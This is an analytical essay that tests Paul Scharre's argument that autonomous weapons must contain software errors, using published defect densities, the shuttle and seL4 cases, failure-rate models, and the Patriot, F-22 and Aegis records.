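# Software defect density and the argument that autonomous weapons will inevitably contain flaws

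## Defects per thousand lines of code, and Scharre's argument from them

Defect density measures software quality as the number of known mistakes in a program divided by the program's size. Software engineers use it to compare programs and to judge whether a new one is ready for release. It is also used in the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Paul Scharre, a policy analyst who led the group that drafted the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, concluded from published defect rates and the size of modern military software that such software must contain errors. He also argues that accidents with autonomous weapons are inevitable, which is a separate claim that needs different support.

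### The measure

A defect (engineers also say "fault", and Scharre says "error") is a mistake in a program or its design that can make the program behave wrongly. A failure occurs when the running program does behave wrongly. For example, if a programmer forgets that a sensor can return a reading of exactly zero, and the program divides by that reading, the defect exists from the day the programmer writes the line. The program fails only when the sensor reads zero, which may be next week or never. Whether and when a defect causes a failure depends on the operating conditions, meaning the mix of inputs and situations that the program meets in use.

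Engineers usually measure size in KLOC, thousands of lines of code, so that:

defect density = known defects ÷ KLOC

A program of 20,000 lines in which testers have found 60 defects has a density of 60 ÷ 20 = 3 defects per thousand lines of code (KLOC). This counts only known defects, so if the testers find 40 more in another month, the density rises to 5 even though the program hasn't changed. The figure therefore depends on how thoroughly people looked for mistakes as well as how many the programmers made. To calculate the number of residual defects, the ones still in the program at delivery, someone has to estimate how many the testers missed.

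### The passage and its arithmetic

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) listed reasons why a complex system that follows programmed rules might still surprise its operators, starting with bugs. He wrote that studies put the software industry's average at 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous internal testing had reduced the rate to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. But in systems with millions of lines, he wrote, "some errors are inevitable". His footnote for the rates cites the 2004 edition of Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete*, and the next footnote treats the space shuttle's much smaller program as an exception.

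Two years later, Scharre repeated the passage almost unchanged in chapter 9 of *Army of None* (2018). He added that the F-22 fighter has 1.7 million lines of code, the F-35 has 24 million and a modern luxury car has around 100 million.

Scharre leaves the reader to multiply his error rates by the line counts, and other sources give different counts. In June 2012 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the F-35's software had grown to over 24 million lines, of which only 9.5 million were on board the aircraft. It put the on-board code at about three times the F-22's, which implies roughly three million lines for the F-22, well above Scharre's 1.7 million. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon not prepared for software updates at the speed of war* (2022) gave the F-35 eight million lines and a 2020 Mercedes S-Class just over 30 million, less than a third of Scharre's figure for a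 luxury car. The table applies both of his error rates to the different counts for the two fighters.

| Software | Lines of code | Errors at 0.1–0.5 per KLOC | Errors at 15–50 per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-22, Scharre's count | 1.7 million | 170–850 | 25,500–85,000 |
| F-35, Scharre's count | 24 million | 2,400–12,000 | 360,000–1.2 million |
| F-35, on-board code only, 2012 | 9.5 million | 950–4,750 | 142,500–475,000 |
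| F-35, 2022 count | 8 million | 800–4,000 | 120,000–400,000 |

These figures are nearly useless for estimating how many errors the F-35 has, because the highest figure for the 24-million-line count is 500 times the lowest. They are much better evidence that the number isn't zero. The smallest entry in the table is 170, and if defects occur independently and at a steady rate, a program expected to have 170 of them has about a 1 in 10^74 chance of having none. For the expected number in 24 million lines to fall below one, the density would have to drop to about 0.00004 per KLOC, some 2,400 times lower than the best rate Scharre quotes. So "inevitable" is a fair word if the rates apply to the program in question. They may not, because they come from an industry average and from unnamed "cases", and Scharre gives no defect count for either fighter.

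### From defects to a failing fleet

Scharre doesn't number the steps of his argument, and he spreads them over several chapters. Put together, they run roughly as follows:

1. A program with millions of lines contains defects.
2. Testing finds many of them and misses some.
3. Some of the defects that remain cause failures in use.
4. When a fully autonomous weapon fails, nobody is in a position to stop it, at least for a while.
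5. Weapons of the same type run the same software, so they share its flaws, and a whole fleet can fail together.

The outcome he fears most is what he calls mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side.

The published defect rates directly support the claim that large programs contain defects. They also give some support to the claim that testing misses some of them, since the range of 0.1 to 0.5 defects per thousand lines describes code that had already been rigorously tested. But Scharre has a better reason for doubting tests, which doesn't depend on defect rates. A complex system can be in more states and combinations of states than anyone could try out, and testers can't test a situation that hasn't occurred to them.

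Defect density is almost no help in predicting failures. A misspelt label on a maintenance screen and a faulty rule for telling a friendly radar from a hostile one each count as one defect, and the count doesn't show how often operating conditions will trigger either. Scharre makes only a conditional claim, that uncaught errors can cause accidents if real operations run into them, and gives one example, a computer crash aboard F-22s crossing the International Date Line. None of the three machines whose code size he gives in the passage is an autonomous weapon. Two are fighters with a pilot aboard and the third is a car. The F-35's code covers everything from basic flight controls to long-range targeting, and a small weapon that only hunts radars might need far less code.

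The claim that nobody can stop the weapon rests on what autonomy means and on what Scharre calls damage potential, the amount of harm a system could do if it went wrong before a person could correct it. For a weapon, this depends on warhead size, the delay before anyone can step in, the speed of its attacks, ammunition and range. He considers four weapons that attack radars and supposes that all share targeting software with a flaw that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy ones.

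- The HARM, a homing missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked. If it goes astray, the operator can decline to fire another.
- The Harpy, a munition that circles over a wide area looking for radars, can stay up for more than two and a half hours and may be impossible to recall. It has more time to find a wrong target, but it can destroy only one.
- A hypothetical drone that asks a person to approve each target might send one missile astray before its controller called a halt.
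- The same drone without the approval step could go on attacking until it ran out of missiles, during a flight of 8 to 24 hours.

All four cases have the same flaw but differ in the damage it causes, so a defect count would not distinguish them. Scharre states that fully autonomous systems are not necessarily more likely to fail than supervised ones.

Software spreads by exact copying, so a single defect can be present in every weapon in a fleet, whether the program has ten other defects or ten thousand. Scharre contrasts this with human error, which tends to vary from person to person, so thousands of soldiers across a battlefield are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. Identical weapons fail together only if they also meet the triggering conditions at around the same time, and weapons in different places may not. In war, however, an enemy who discovers the flaw can create those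 conditions on purpose for every copy within reach.

### Normal accidents

*Army of None* gives the error rates while arguing for Charles Perrow's normal accident theory. Perrow holds that complexity and tight coupling together make accidents unavoidable in the long run, and he calls such accidents "normal" for that reason, not because they are frequent. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled one, a change in one part affects others directly and at once, leaving people no slack to notice and improvise. The textbook case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve on their line closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the indicator light. Then a pressure-release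 valve opened, as it should have, but stuck open, and its own indicator light failed. All of this took thirteen seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and more than two hours to discover the stuck one. Each fault was manageable alone, but nobody had planned for the combination.

In Scharre's account, nothing in that chain was a software defect, and his conclusion about weapons doesn't depend on bugs alone. The 2016 list of reasons for surprise also includes unforeseen interactions between parts, operators who misread what the automation is doing, unexpected conditions in the environment, and hacking. In the book he adds that users can misjudge a machine with millions of lines of code even if the code has no specific bugs. Proving a weapon's program free of defects would therefore answer the passage on error rates but not most of his case. Error rates also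 give limited support to the rest of his case, because a count of defects doesn't measure how parts interact or how tightly they are coupled.

Scharre devotes a chapter to one competitor of Perrow's theory, which is based on high-reliability organizations. These organizations, such as the crews of aircraft carrier flight decks, run hazardous systems with very few accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It then began SUBSAFE, a programme of repeated inspection for every safety-critical component, and by Scharre's account it has not lost a submarine certified under the programme since. He admits that this should not be possible on Perrow's theory. He replies that such organizations learn from daily practice, which war does not offer; that an enemy in war is trying to make the system fail; and that the people who make these organizations reliable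 are absent while a fully autonomous weapon is operating. These are good reasons to doubt that the Navy's record would carry over. Still, the record somewhat weakens the claim that accidents are "inevitable", because planning for an accident that does not happen for half a century is very different from planning for one every three years.

*Machine Failing* (2024) proposes another alternative, that software contributes to military accidents because of how armed forces buy and develop it. If that is right, buyers or developers could change the causes of some accidents that look unavoidable under Perrow's theory.

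### The objection that people err too

In the twelfth chapter of *Army of None*, Scharre considers the objection that people also kill the wrong targets in war, so a machine that did so less often might seem the better choice however many defects its program had. He calls this a red herring. He thinks militaries should automate specific tasks that machines do better than people, but he sees a person who can step in as a different kind of safeguard. He compares the difference to that between a pilot flying on autopilot and an aircraft with nobody in the cockpit. Since any system will fail at some point, he is concerned with how much damage it could do before someone intervenes and whether that risk is acceptable.

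This is a good answer to anyone who looks only at how often a weapon errs, but "red herring" seems too strong. Scharre defines risk as the probability of failure together with its consequences, and a weapon that failed a hundred times less often would do less total harm even if each failure were ten times worse. Whether any autonomous weapon could fail that rarely is an open question that defect density can't settle.

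The answer also assumes that the operator would intervene, and Scharre acknowledges that this assumption can be unreliable. He blames the Patriot air-defence system's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 partly on operators who trusted the machine too much, and he concludes that people cannot act as an independent safeguard once they defer to its judgment. A supervised weapon with an inattentive operator is closer to an autonomous one than his comparison suggests. Even so, the Patriot crews were able to halt the system once they saw that something was wrong, and a fully autonomous version would have had nobody to do that.

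## Where the published error rates come from, and how low they have been driven

Scharre cites the 2004 edition of *Code Complete* for his average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, but Bugayenko, in the lecture slides *Defects Density*, quotes the same edition as giving "about 1-25 errors per 1000 lines of code for delivered software".

The higher range probably comes from the first edition of McConnell's *Code Complete* (1993). Murdico, in *Bugs per lines of code*, quotes the book as giving 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 delivered lines, without naming the edition, and the newest study cited in the passage dates from 1992. The lower range doesn't look like a misprint, because the publisher's list of corrections to *Code Complete, Second Edition* (2004), which runs to June 2015, doesn't change the error rates. So McConnell seems to have lowered his average between editions, and Scharre seems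 to have used the old figure with the new edition's date.

Scharre says the F-35 has 24 million lines of code. At 1 to 25 errors per 1,000 lines, that code would contain 24,000 to 600,000 errors, instead of 360,000 to 1.2 million. The low estimate is one-fifteenth of what it was, but still far above zero.

Other sources also suggest that 15 to 50 defects per 1,000 lines is too high for finished software. In the 1990s, Norman Fenton wrote in *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement* that American and European companies averaged roughly 5 to 10 known defects per 1,000 lines after release, and that people in the industry considered anything below 2 good. The 15 to 50 range looks more like the rate for untested code, which Linger put at 30 to 50 in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* (1993).

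### How Microsoft reached 0.5 and IBM reached 0.1

The two ends of Scharre's lower range, 0.1 to 0.5, come from different companies that used different methods. The 0.5 is Microsoft's rate for released products, compared with 10 to 20 during in-house testing. According to Murdico, McConnell attributed the lower rate to independent testing combined with programmers reading one another's code, so Scharre is roughly right to credit internal testing.

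He is wrong about the 0.1, which comes from "cleanroom" development, a method pioneered by Harlan Mills that aims to prevent defects. As Linger, who worked at IBM's cleanroom centre, describes it, the developers first write a precise specification of the behaviour that users will see, then work out what data the program must store, and finally work out the procedures that produce the behaviour. At each step they check by mathematical reasoning that the more detailed version still does what the previous one did. The developers never run the program. A separate team runs it for the first time, on test cases chosen to resemble expected use, and estimates its reliability. That team sends any errors back to the developers, but its job is to measure quality, and Linger calls "testing in quality" an impossible task.

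Linger's best-documented case is an IBM tool for reorganising programs written in the business language COBOL. The team wrote 52,000 lines of new code and made 179 corrections during testing, or 3.4 per 1,000 lines. Linger gives 30 to 50 per 1,000 for ordinary code at the same stage, so most of the improvement came before anyone had run the program. Customers later found about 0.1 errors per 1,000 lines.

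Linger was promoting the method, and his projects were small by military standards. The largest he listed had 170,000 lines, less than a hundredth of Scharre's count for the F-35. These projects don't show that a team could reach 0.1 errors per thousand lines on a program with millions of lines. If it couldn't, Scharre's lowest estimate for the F-35, 2,400 errors, is too low, and his conclusion is better supported than his figures suggest.

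### Defects made and defects removed

A single rate for finished software combines two things, how many mistakes people make and how many they catch. The consultant Capers Jones separates them. In *Software Quality Metrics* (2012), he starts from what he calls the defect potential, the total number of mistakes that a project will produce in its requirements, design, code and documents, and in botched repairs. Each check then removes a share of whatever is left:

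delivered defects = defect potential × (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … 

where e₁ is the share that the first check removes, e₂ the share that the second removes, and so on. Jones works through two invented projects that each start with 1,000 defects. One relies on testing alone. The other begins with static analysis, in which a tool scans the code without running it, and with formal inspections by people.

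| Check | Testing only: share removed | Defects left | With earlier checks: share removed | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | – | 1,000 | 60% | 400 |
| Inspection | – | 1,000 | 85% | 60 |
| Unit test | 25% | 750 | 30% | 42 |
| Function test | 27% | 548 | 33% | 28 |
| Regression test | 25% | 411 | 30% | 20 |
| Performance test | 12% | 361 | 17% | 16 |
| Component test | 33% | 242 | 37% | 10 |
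| System test | 35% | 157 | 40% | 6 |
| Acceptance test | 15% | 134 | 15% | 5 |

In the first project, seven rounds of testing leave 134 defects, because no round finds much more than a third of what remains. In the second, the two earlier checks remove 940 of the 1,000 defects before testing starts, and 5 remain at delivery. Jones also puts the cost of the second project slightly lower, at $120,000 against $125,000. The percentages are illustrative, and his company built a tool for this kind of modelling, so they are not independent measurements. But they show why a large program is hard to clear of defects. If each check catches only a share of the defects, the number left grows with the number at the start, so the process that leaves 5 out of 1,000 would leave 5,000 out of a million.

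Jones measures such a process by its defect removal efficiency, the percentage of all defects found up to 90 days after release that were removed before release. If developers remove 95 defects before release and users report 5 in the next 90 days, the efficiency is 95%. This figure depends on when the counting stops. A rival benchmarking group stops after 30 days, when Jones estimates that users have made only about a fifth of their 90-day reports. The same program would then score about 99%.

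### What counts as a defect, and what counts as a line

McConnell (1997), in a magazine column, imagines a product of 100,000 lines of code in which developers find 650 defects before release and users report 50 afterwards. Its defect density can legitimately be given as 7 per 1,000 lines, counting all the defects, or as 0.5, counting only those that users reported.

Fenton complains that software engineers have never agreed on which defects to count. Some studies count only failures after release, others count every known fault, and others start counting at an arbitrary stage of testing. Linger estimates that a project reporting five errors per 1,000 lines in a later round of testing might have reported 25 or more if it had counted from the first time the code ran. Fenton also notes that different rules for counting lines can change the measured size of a program by a factor of up to five,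 even within one programming language. Outsiders cannot check most of the benchmarks, because companies rarely publish their own rates and the few published figures mostly describe anonymous firms.

Fenton also recalls that Hewlett-Packard had several systems with no reported defects after release, and it turned out that nobody had ever used them.

Jones objects to lines of code for a different reason. He imagines a small application that needs twice as many lines in C as in Java.

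| | C version | Java version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Defects in the code | 30 | 15 |
| Defects from requirements, design, documents and bad repairs | 35 | 35 |
| All defects | 65 | 50 |
| Defects per 1,000 lines | 32.5 | 50 |
| Defects per function point | 3.25 | 2.5 |

The Java version has fewer defects in total but more per 1,000 lines, because the 35 defects that don't come from coding are spread over half as many lines. Jones prefers function points, a unit of size based on what the software does for its user, which put the two versions in the right order. He calls line counts "professional malpractice" for economic analysis, but he accepts them for other purposes, such as measuring coding speed or how much of a program the tests cover. Function points come in many variants, though, and Jones admits that counting them by hand is slow and expensive.

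All this makes it risky to multiply a fighter's line count by an average from one set of programs, decades old and in various languages. Multiplying this way also means assuming that defects are spread evenly, which they aren't. Fenton and his colleagues studied a commercial system of 1.7 million lines, the size Scharre gives for the F-22. Users reported 481 faults in a year, or about 0.3 per 1,000 lines. The smallest of its 28 subsystems, with 4,000 lines, accounted for 80 of them, a rate of 20 per 1,000.

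That study is better evidence for Scharre's conclusion than the averages are, because people actually found the 481 faults. It also gives reason to be cautious about the averages, since Scharre's range of 15 to 50 implies at least 25,500 errors in a program of that size, more than 50 times what users reported. Some of the gap must be faults that nobody ran into that year, but nobody knows how much.

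### The space shuttle's "zero"

Scharre makes an exception for the space shuttle, saying that NASA had reduced the errors in its roughly 500,000 lines of code to zero. But the magazine article he cites, Fishman's *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996), reports that the last three versions of the 420,000-line program had one error each and the last eleven had 17 in total. Scharre may have taken the zero from *Code Complete*, since Murdico's summary of the book lists the shuttle as having zero defects in 500,000 lines. Fishman could also mislead readers, because he calls the software "bug-free" just before giving the error counts.

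One error in 420,000 lines is about 0.0024 per 1,000, roughly one-fortieth of the cleanroom rate. At that density, 24 million lines would still contain about 57 errors.

The shuttle group kept its error rate low through extensive documentation and checking. The specification for adding satellite navigation, a change of 6,366 lines, ran to 2,500 pages. One team wrote the code and another, with its own boss, tried to break it. The group recorded every error in a database and, after fixing one, looked for others of the same kind. After a rounding mistake stopped the shuttle's robot arm in a training simulation, for example, the programmers found eight similar calculations elsewhere, one of which could have cut communications with the ground. By Fishman's account, the group found 85% of its errors before formal testing and 99.9% before delivery.

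Fishman could report only the errors known in 1996. James Orr, who had worked on checking the shuttle's flight software, gives a later count in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015). He reports that the software still contained more than 300 errors at the time of the Challenger accident in January 1986, almost five years after the first flight. Engineers found them over the next 25 years. If the program was about as long in 1986 as it was when Fishman wrote, that is roughly 0.7 errors per 1,000 lines, which is worse than Microsoft's 0.5. The comparison is unfair to NASA, though, because few companies spend 25 years looking for errors in a program.

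Orr describes seven errors that could have killed a crew and were in the software during a crewed flight or launch attempt. One had been there since before the first flight. If a second main engine had failed during a particular second and a half of an emergency abort, the software could have fired the steering jets with no propellant available. An early audit looked for this type of mistake but missed it. Engineers noticed it in March 1986, while reviewing the code for an unrelated upgrade. Orr lists no further errors this serious in flown software after flights resumed in 1988.

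NASA also flew with errors that it knew about. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes waivers by which managers accepted a known error as a tolerable risk, and reports at least three such waivers on a single mission. *Sasquatch, El Dorado and Bug-free Software* (2014), by a former NASA engineer, cites the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who counted 16 errors of the highest severity in the first ten years. Eight of them stayed in the flight code, and operators avoided the commands that might trigger them. Another error, which a programmer introduced in 1989, caused a communications fault aboard the shuttle Endeavour about two decades later.

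Leveson admires the shuttle software but rejects the claim that it was perfect. In *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war*, an essay for the Nautilus Institute, she cites its "extraordinarily low level of software errors in flight" as evidence that software can be more reliable than it usually is. The contractor that maintained it, United Space Alliance (2001), stated that nobody had discovered a critical error in flight and that the few lesser errors found there had never kept a mission from meeting an objective. This fits Orr's account, in which engineers and crews found the seven errors on the ground. The shuttle is good evidence that a determined organization can make defects rare and keep the worst of them from doing harm, but it is not an exception to the rule that large programs contain errors.

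### Proof in place of counting

A better candidate is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls what every other program may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia published a computer-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code always behave as their specification requires. Unlike a set of tests, the proof covers every possible input. If its assumptions hold, some common kinds of defect, such as writing to the wrong part of memory, cannot occur in that code.

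The original proof assumed that the hardware worked, that a short stretch of hand-written low-level code was correct, and that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, made no mistakes. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. No such proof can show that the specification describes the right behaviour. If a weapon's specification described hostile radars in a way that also fitted some friendly ones, a program could match it perfectly and still attack the wrong target.

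The seL4 kernel is a counterexample to the claim that all software must contain coding errors, but it doesn't refute Scharre, because the F-35's code, by his count, is nearly 3,000 times the size of the kernel.

### What it would cost to do this for millions of lines

Scharre considers the shuttle's process "entirely unfeasible" at that scale. The shuttle's budget allows a rough check of this claim, which is about money and labour. According to a summary of the 1993 assessment from the National Academies Press, the complete process of developing and checking the software cost about $100 million a year, or some $240 for each line of flight code. At that rate, 24 million lines would cost about $5.7 billion a year in the dollars of the time, and the eight million lines in the 2022 count for the F-35 would cost about $1.9 billion. Those sums are enormous, but not obviously impossible for a major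 weapons programme.

Costs may well rise faster than size, however, since a larger program has more parts that can interfere with one another. Constellation, NASA's planned successor to the shuttle, would have needed hundreds of millions of lines of code by estimates of the time. The engineer who wrote *Sasquatch, El Dorado and Bug-free Software* later worked on it and thought that the shuttle's methods would have failed there "even with an infinite amount of money". The shuttle group also had advantages that the developers of a new weapon would lack. By the time of Fishman's article, it had spent many years maintaining one program. The flight code also relied on tools and simulators that took another 1.4 million lines, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). Those lines had to be just as good, because a flaw in them could hide errors in the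 flight software.

Developers can reserve the expensive methods for the code that selects targets and releases weapons, if that code is small and a kernel like seL4 keeps faults elsewhere from reaching it. Most of the cost of these methods is skilled labour, so AI systems that write proofs would make them cheaper and extend them to larger programs. Someone would still have to decide what the specification should require.

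## What software in service shows about errors and accidents

Since even the most expensive methods leave some defects in a large program, the danger depends on how often the remaining ones cause failures. Edward Adams of IBM published the classic measurements in 1984. He used several years of failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products to estimate how often a user would run into each defect. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprinted his data, and the table gives the averages.

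| Average time for one such defect to cause a failure | Share of defects | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years of use | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column is each group's share of defects divided by its average time, scaled so that the column adds up to 100%. Defects that cause a failure at least once every five years on average make up 1.4% of all defects and account for 53.7% of failures. The two groups that cause failures least often make up 61.6% of defects and account for 2.9% of failures. The pattern was almost the same in all nine products.

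If a program had 2,400 defects, Scharre's lowest estimate for the F-35, with the same mix of frequent and rare defects that Adams found, it would fail about 20 times per year of use. Fixing the 34 defects that cause the most failures would cut the failure rate by more than half. Fixing the 1,478 that cause failures least often would cut it by 3%, so users would hardly notice this three-fifths drop in defect density.

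Adams's figures cover only defects that somebody eventually ran into, so they leave out the rarest ones. They also measure how often failures happen, not how much harm they do, and a failure that comes once in 500 years of use could be the one that kills people. Adams concluded that once code has been in use for long enough, the typical user does better to wait for a defect to cause trouble than to install fixes in advance. One reason is that fixes introduce new defects. According to Cobb and Mills, most of the failures Adams traced began with an attempt to fix an earlier failure. Waiting is much less reasonable for a weapon than for an office computer, where it makes sense.

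### Which parts of a program fail

Defects also cluster in particular parts of a program. In the 1.7-million-line system Fenton studied, the smallest subsystem had 0.2% of the code but 17% of the year's faults. The average defect density of an aircraft's software is therefore a poor guide to the defect density of the part that chooses targets.

Developers would like to use the faults they find in testing to predict which parts of a program will fail later. In *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, Fenton and Ohlsson (2000) checked whether this works on two releases of Ericsson's telephone-switching software. Most of the faults found before release, 93% in one case and 77% in the other, were in modules that had no faults after release, so a high fault count in testing did not mean that a module would fail later.

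Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, concluded that a module's fault density before release is "worse than nothing" as a guide to its quality. They thought differences in testing effort probably explained this. Testers who work hard on a module find many faults, which the developers then remove, while a module with few recorded faults may have had little testing. They couldn't check this explanation because they had no data on testing effort.

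Two replications have given the finding little support. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) repeated the analysis on five later releases of an Ericsson product. Modules with no faults after release had contained only 2% to 26% of the faults found before release. An earlier replication by Andersson and Runeson had found 13% to 36%. In both studies, modules with many faults before release tended to have many afterwards. The 2013 study's post-release faults came only from tests at customers' sites, not from operation, but including faults from operation could only have lowered its percentages.

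"Worse than nothing" is too strong as a general rule, because how well test results predict later faults varies from project to project, probably with the effort that goes into testing. Fenton and Neil's *A Critique of Software Defect Prediction Models* gives a broader and safer warning that prediction models are weak because nobody knows how defects relate to failures. In *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement*, Fenton complains that organisations use "fault density" and "failure rate" almost interchangeably, although fault density is measured per line of code and failure rate per hour of use.

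### A worst case from the number of defects

Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield linked a program's defect count to its failure rate by assuming the worst about how often each defect causes failures. *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments* (Bloomfield and Guerra, 2002) gives the result that if a program has N defects at release and has since run for T hours, its expected failure rate is at most N/(eT), where e is about 2.718.

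1. Suppose a defect causes failures at an average rate of r per hour, and the developers fix it as soon as it causes one. The probability that it is still there after T hours is e^(−rT).
2. Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is therefore r × e^(−rT).
3. If r is large, the defect has almost certainly shown itself and gone. If r is tiny, it hardly matters. The contribution is greatest when r = 1/T, and there it equals 1/(eT).
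4. N defects together contribute at most N/(eT).

With 2,400 defects and 100,000 hours of use, the limit is 2,400 ÷ 271,828 failures per hour, or about one failure in 113 hours. The hours can come from a whole fleet, as long as a failure in one copy leads to a fix in all of them. If the 2,400 defects had the mix of rates that Adams found, and a year of use meant a year of continuous running, the same reasoning would give about one failure in 1,200 hours, roughly a tenth of the worst-case rate. Bloomfield and Guerra found that the limit usually overstates the failure rate by a factor of 3 to 10, though the factor can be far greater.

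Because the formula gives an upper limit, it can help show that software is reliable enough, but not that it is dangerous. It also needs a good estimate of N. At Scharre's highest estimate for the F-35, 1.2 million errors, the limit after 100,000 hours is more than four failures an hour, which is too high to be useful. Bloomfield and Guerra estimate N much as Jones does, but published figures for the share of faults that each check catches can mislead. In a small safety-critical project, they found that design and code reviews caught at most about 30% of the faults, compared with 40% to 90% in the literature.

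The limit also holds only if fixes work without adding new defects, which Adams's evidence makes doubtful, and if operating conditions stay the same. A weapon like the Harpy, which flies for about two and a half hours, would need some 40,000 flights to build up 100,000 hours, so most of its hours would have to come from simulation, which includes only the conditions that testers thought of.

An enemy changes the operating conditions on purpose. A defect that ordinary use would trigger once in 5,000 years can cause a failure today if somebody works out the trigger and supplies it. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (The Next Web, October 2026) says security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models.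 PHP gets far more hours of use than any weapon, so by the formula an accidental failure from either flaw would look very unlikely, but low odds of an accident don't protect against someone who is looking for flaws. Within days attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, though *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026) reported no mass exploitation.

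A long record of safe use in peacetime is weak evidence about how a weapon's software will behave when someone is trying to break it. This is true even though an enemy can't download the weapon's code as easily as PHP's, and the weapon's developers can run the same kind of audit first.

### Three military cases

On February 25, 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The GAO's report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the computer kept time. It counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on, then multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits. The computer kept only 24 bits, so each tenth of a second came out short by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

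100 × 3,600 × 10 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The Patriot used its clock time to calculate where its radar should search for the missile next. According to the GAO, an error of that size shifted the search area by 687 metres, compared with 55 metres after eight hours of running.

This coding defect became deadly because of how people used the system. The Army had expected crews to run a Patriot for much shorter periods. As Jeffrey Ding recounts in *Machine Failing*, specialists already knew about the problem and had written a patch, but they didn't give it priority because they doubted that anyone would go so long without restarting the computer. The patch reached Dhahran the day after the attack. The Patriot's overall defect density had nothing to do with the outcome.

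The F-22 failure looks more purely like a case of bad code. Scharre writes that eight of the fighters lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the International Date Line in 2007, and got back by following their tanker aircraft. If so, it is the best example of his point about shared software, since one mistake disabled several aircraft at once. But the public evidence is thin. The vivid details seem to come from a retired general, Don Shepperd, who described the incident on CNN that February. The Air Force acknowledged a software problem but has not published an investigation that identifies the faulty code, so it's unclear whether a programmer made a mistake or the specification overlooked the date line.

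In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, and an American F-16 fired on a third battery whose radar had locked on to it. Scharre states that in these incidents the Patriot tracked targets and attacked them when its crews allowed it to, and did not break down. Its rules could misclassify an aircraft as a missile aimed at the radar. Testers had noticed this before the war, but nobody corrected the rules or taught crews about the problem. The equipment for recognising friendly aircraft was also unreliable, and interference between nearby radars could create false missile tracks. The main causes were therefore wrong or incomplete requirements and crews who trusted the machine too much, so the shootdowns could have happened even if the code had matched its specification perfectly.

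Army investigators called the rate of these incidents unacceptable because they made up three of the Patriot's 12 engagements. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same phase of the war, so there was only one shootdown per 20,500 sorties. A fault that rarely matters on any one flight can still kill people in a large war.

### Open deficiencies in the F-35

The Pentagon's operational testing office reported 871 open deficiencies in the F-35 in its annual report for fiscal year 2020. Scharre's line count implies far more errors, from 2,400 at his lowest rate to 600,000 at the top of McConnell's later range. The difference does not show that these predictions are too high.

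The official list includes hardware as well as software problems, and it omits problems the programme has closed and defects nobody has found. A single entry can stem from several mistakes in the code, or from none if the specification is wrong. Shape of Code's *Fault density* (2017) adds that most faults go unreported and that heavier use exposes more. The list could therefore grow because pilots flew more, even if the software had improved. The 871 deficiencies confirm that a heavily tested fighter goes into service with known problems, but they don't show which end of the predicted range is closer to the truth.

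### Safety records and the case against inevitability

Scharre reports the best evidence against his claim that accidents are inevitable. Aegis, which links radar to weapons on more than 80 US Navy ships, can fire without a person approving each shot. In 1988 the crew of one Aegis ship, the USS Vincennes, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. No similar incident occurred in the nearly thirty years before Scharre wrote.

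Scharre credits the crews. Months before a deployment, a ship's officers write and test the rules for what Aegis may attack, and only the captain can activate them. On arrival, the crew runs the rules with a hardware switch preventing any weapon from firing, to see whether anything in the area would trigger them. In a simulation Scharre watched, the sailors enabled firing just before an automatic shot and disabled it again as soon as the missile had launched.

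This record is impressive, but Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Aegis training centre, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months without any automatic rules active. Thirty years of Aegis deployments may therefore include very few hours when the computer could have fired by itself. The record shows that trained people can keep a dangerous automated system under control, largely by leaving the automation off until they need it, but they can't do this once they have launched a fully autonomous weapon.

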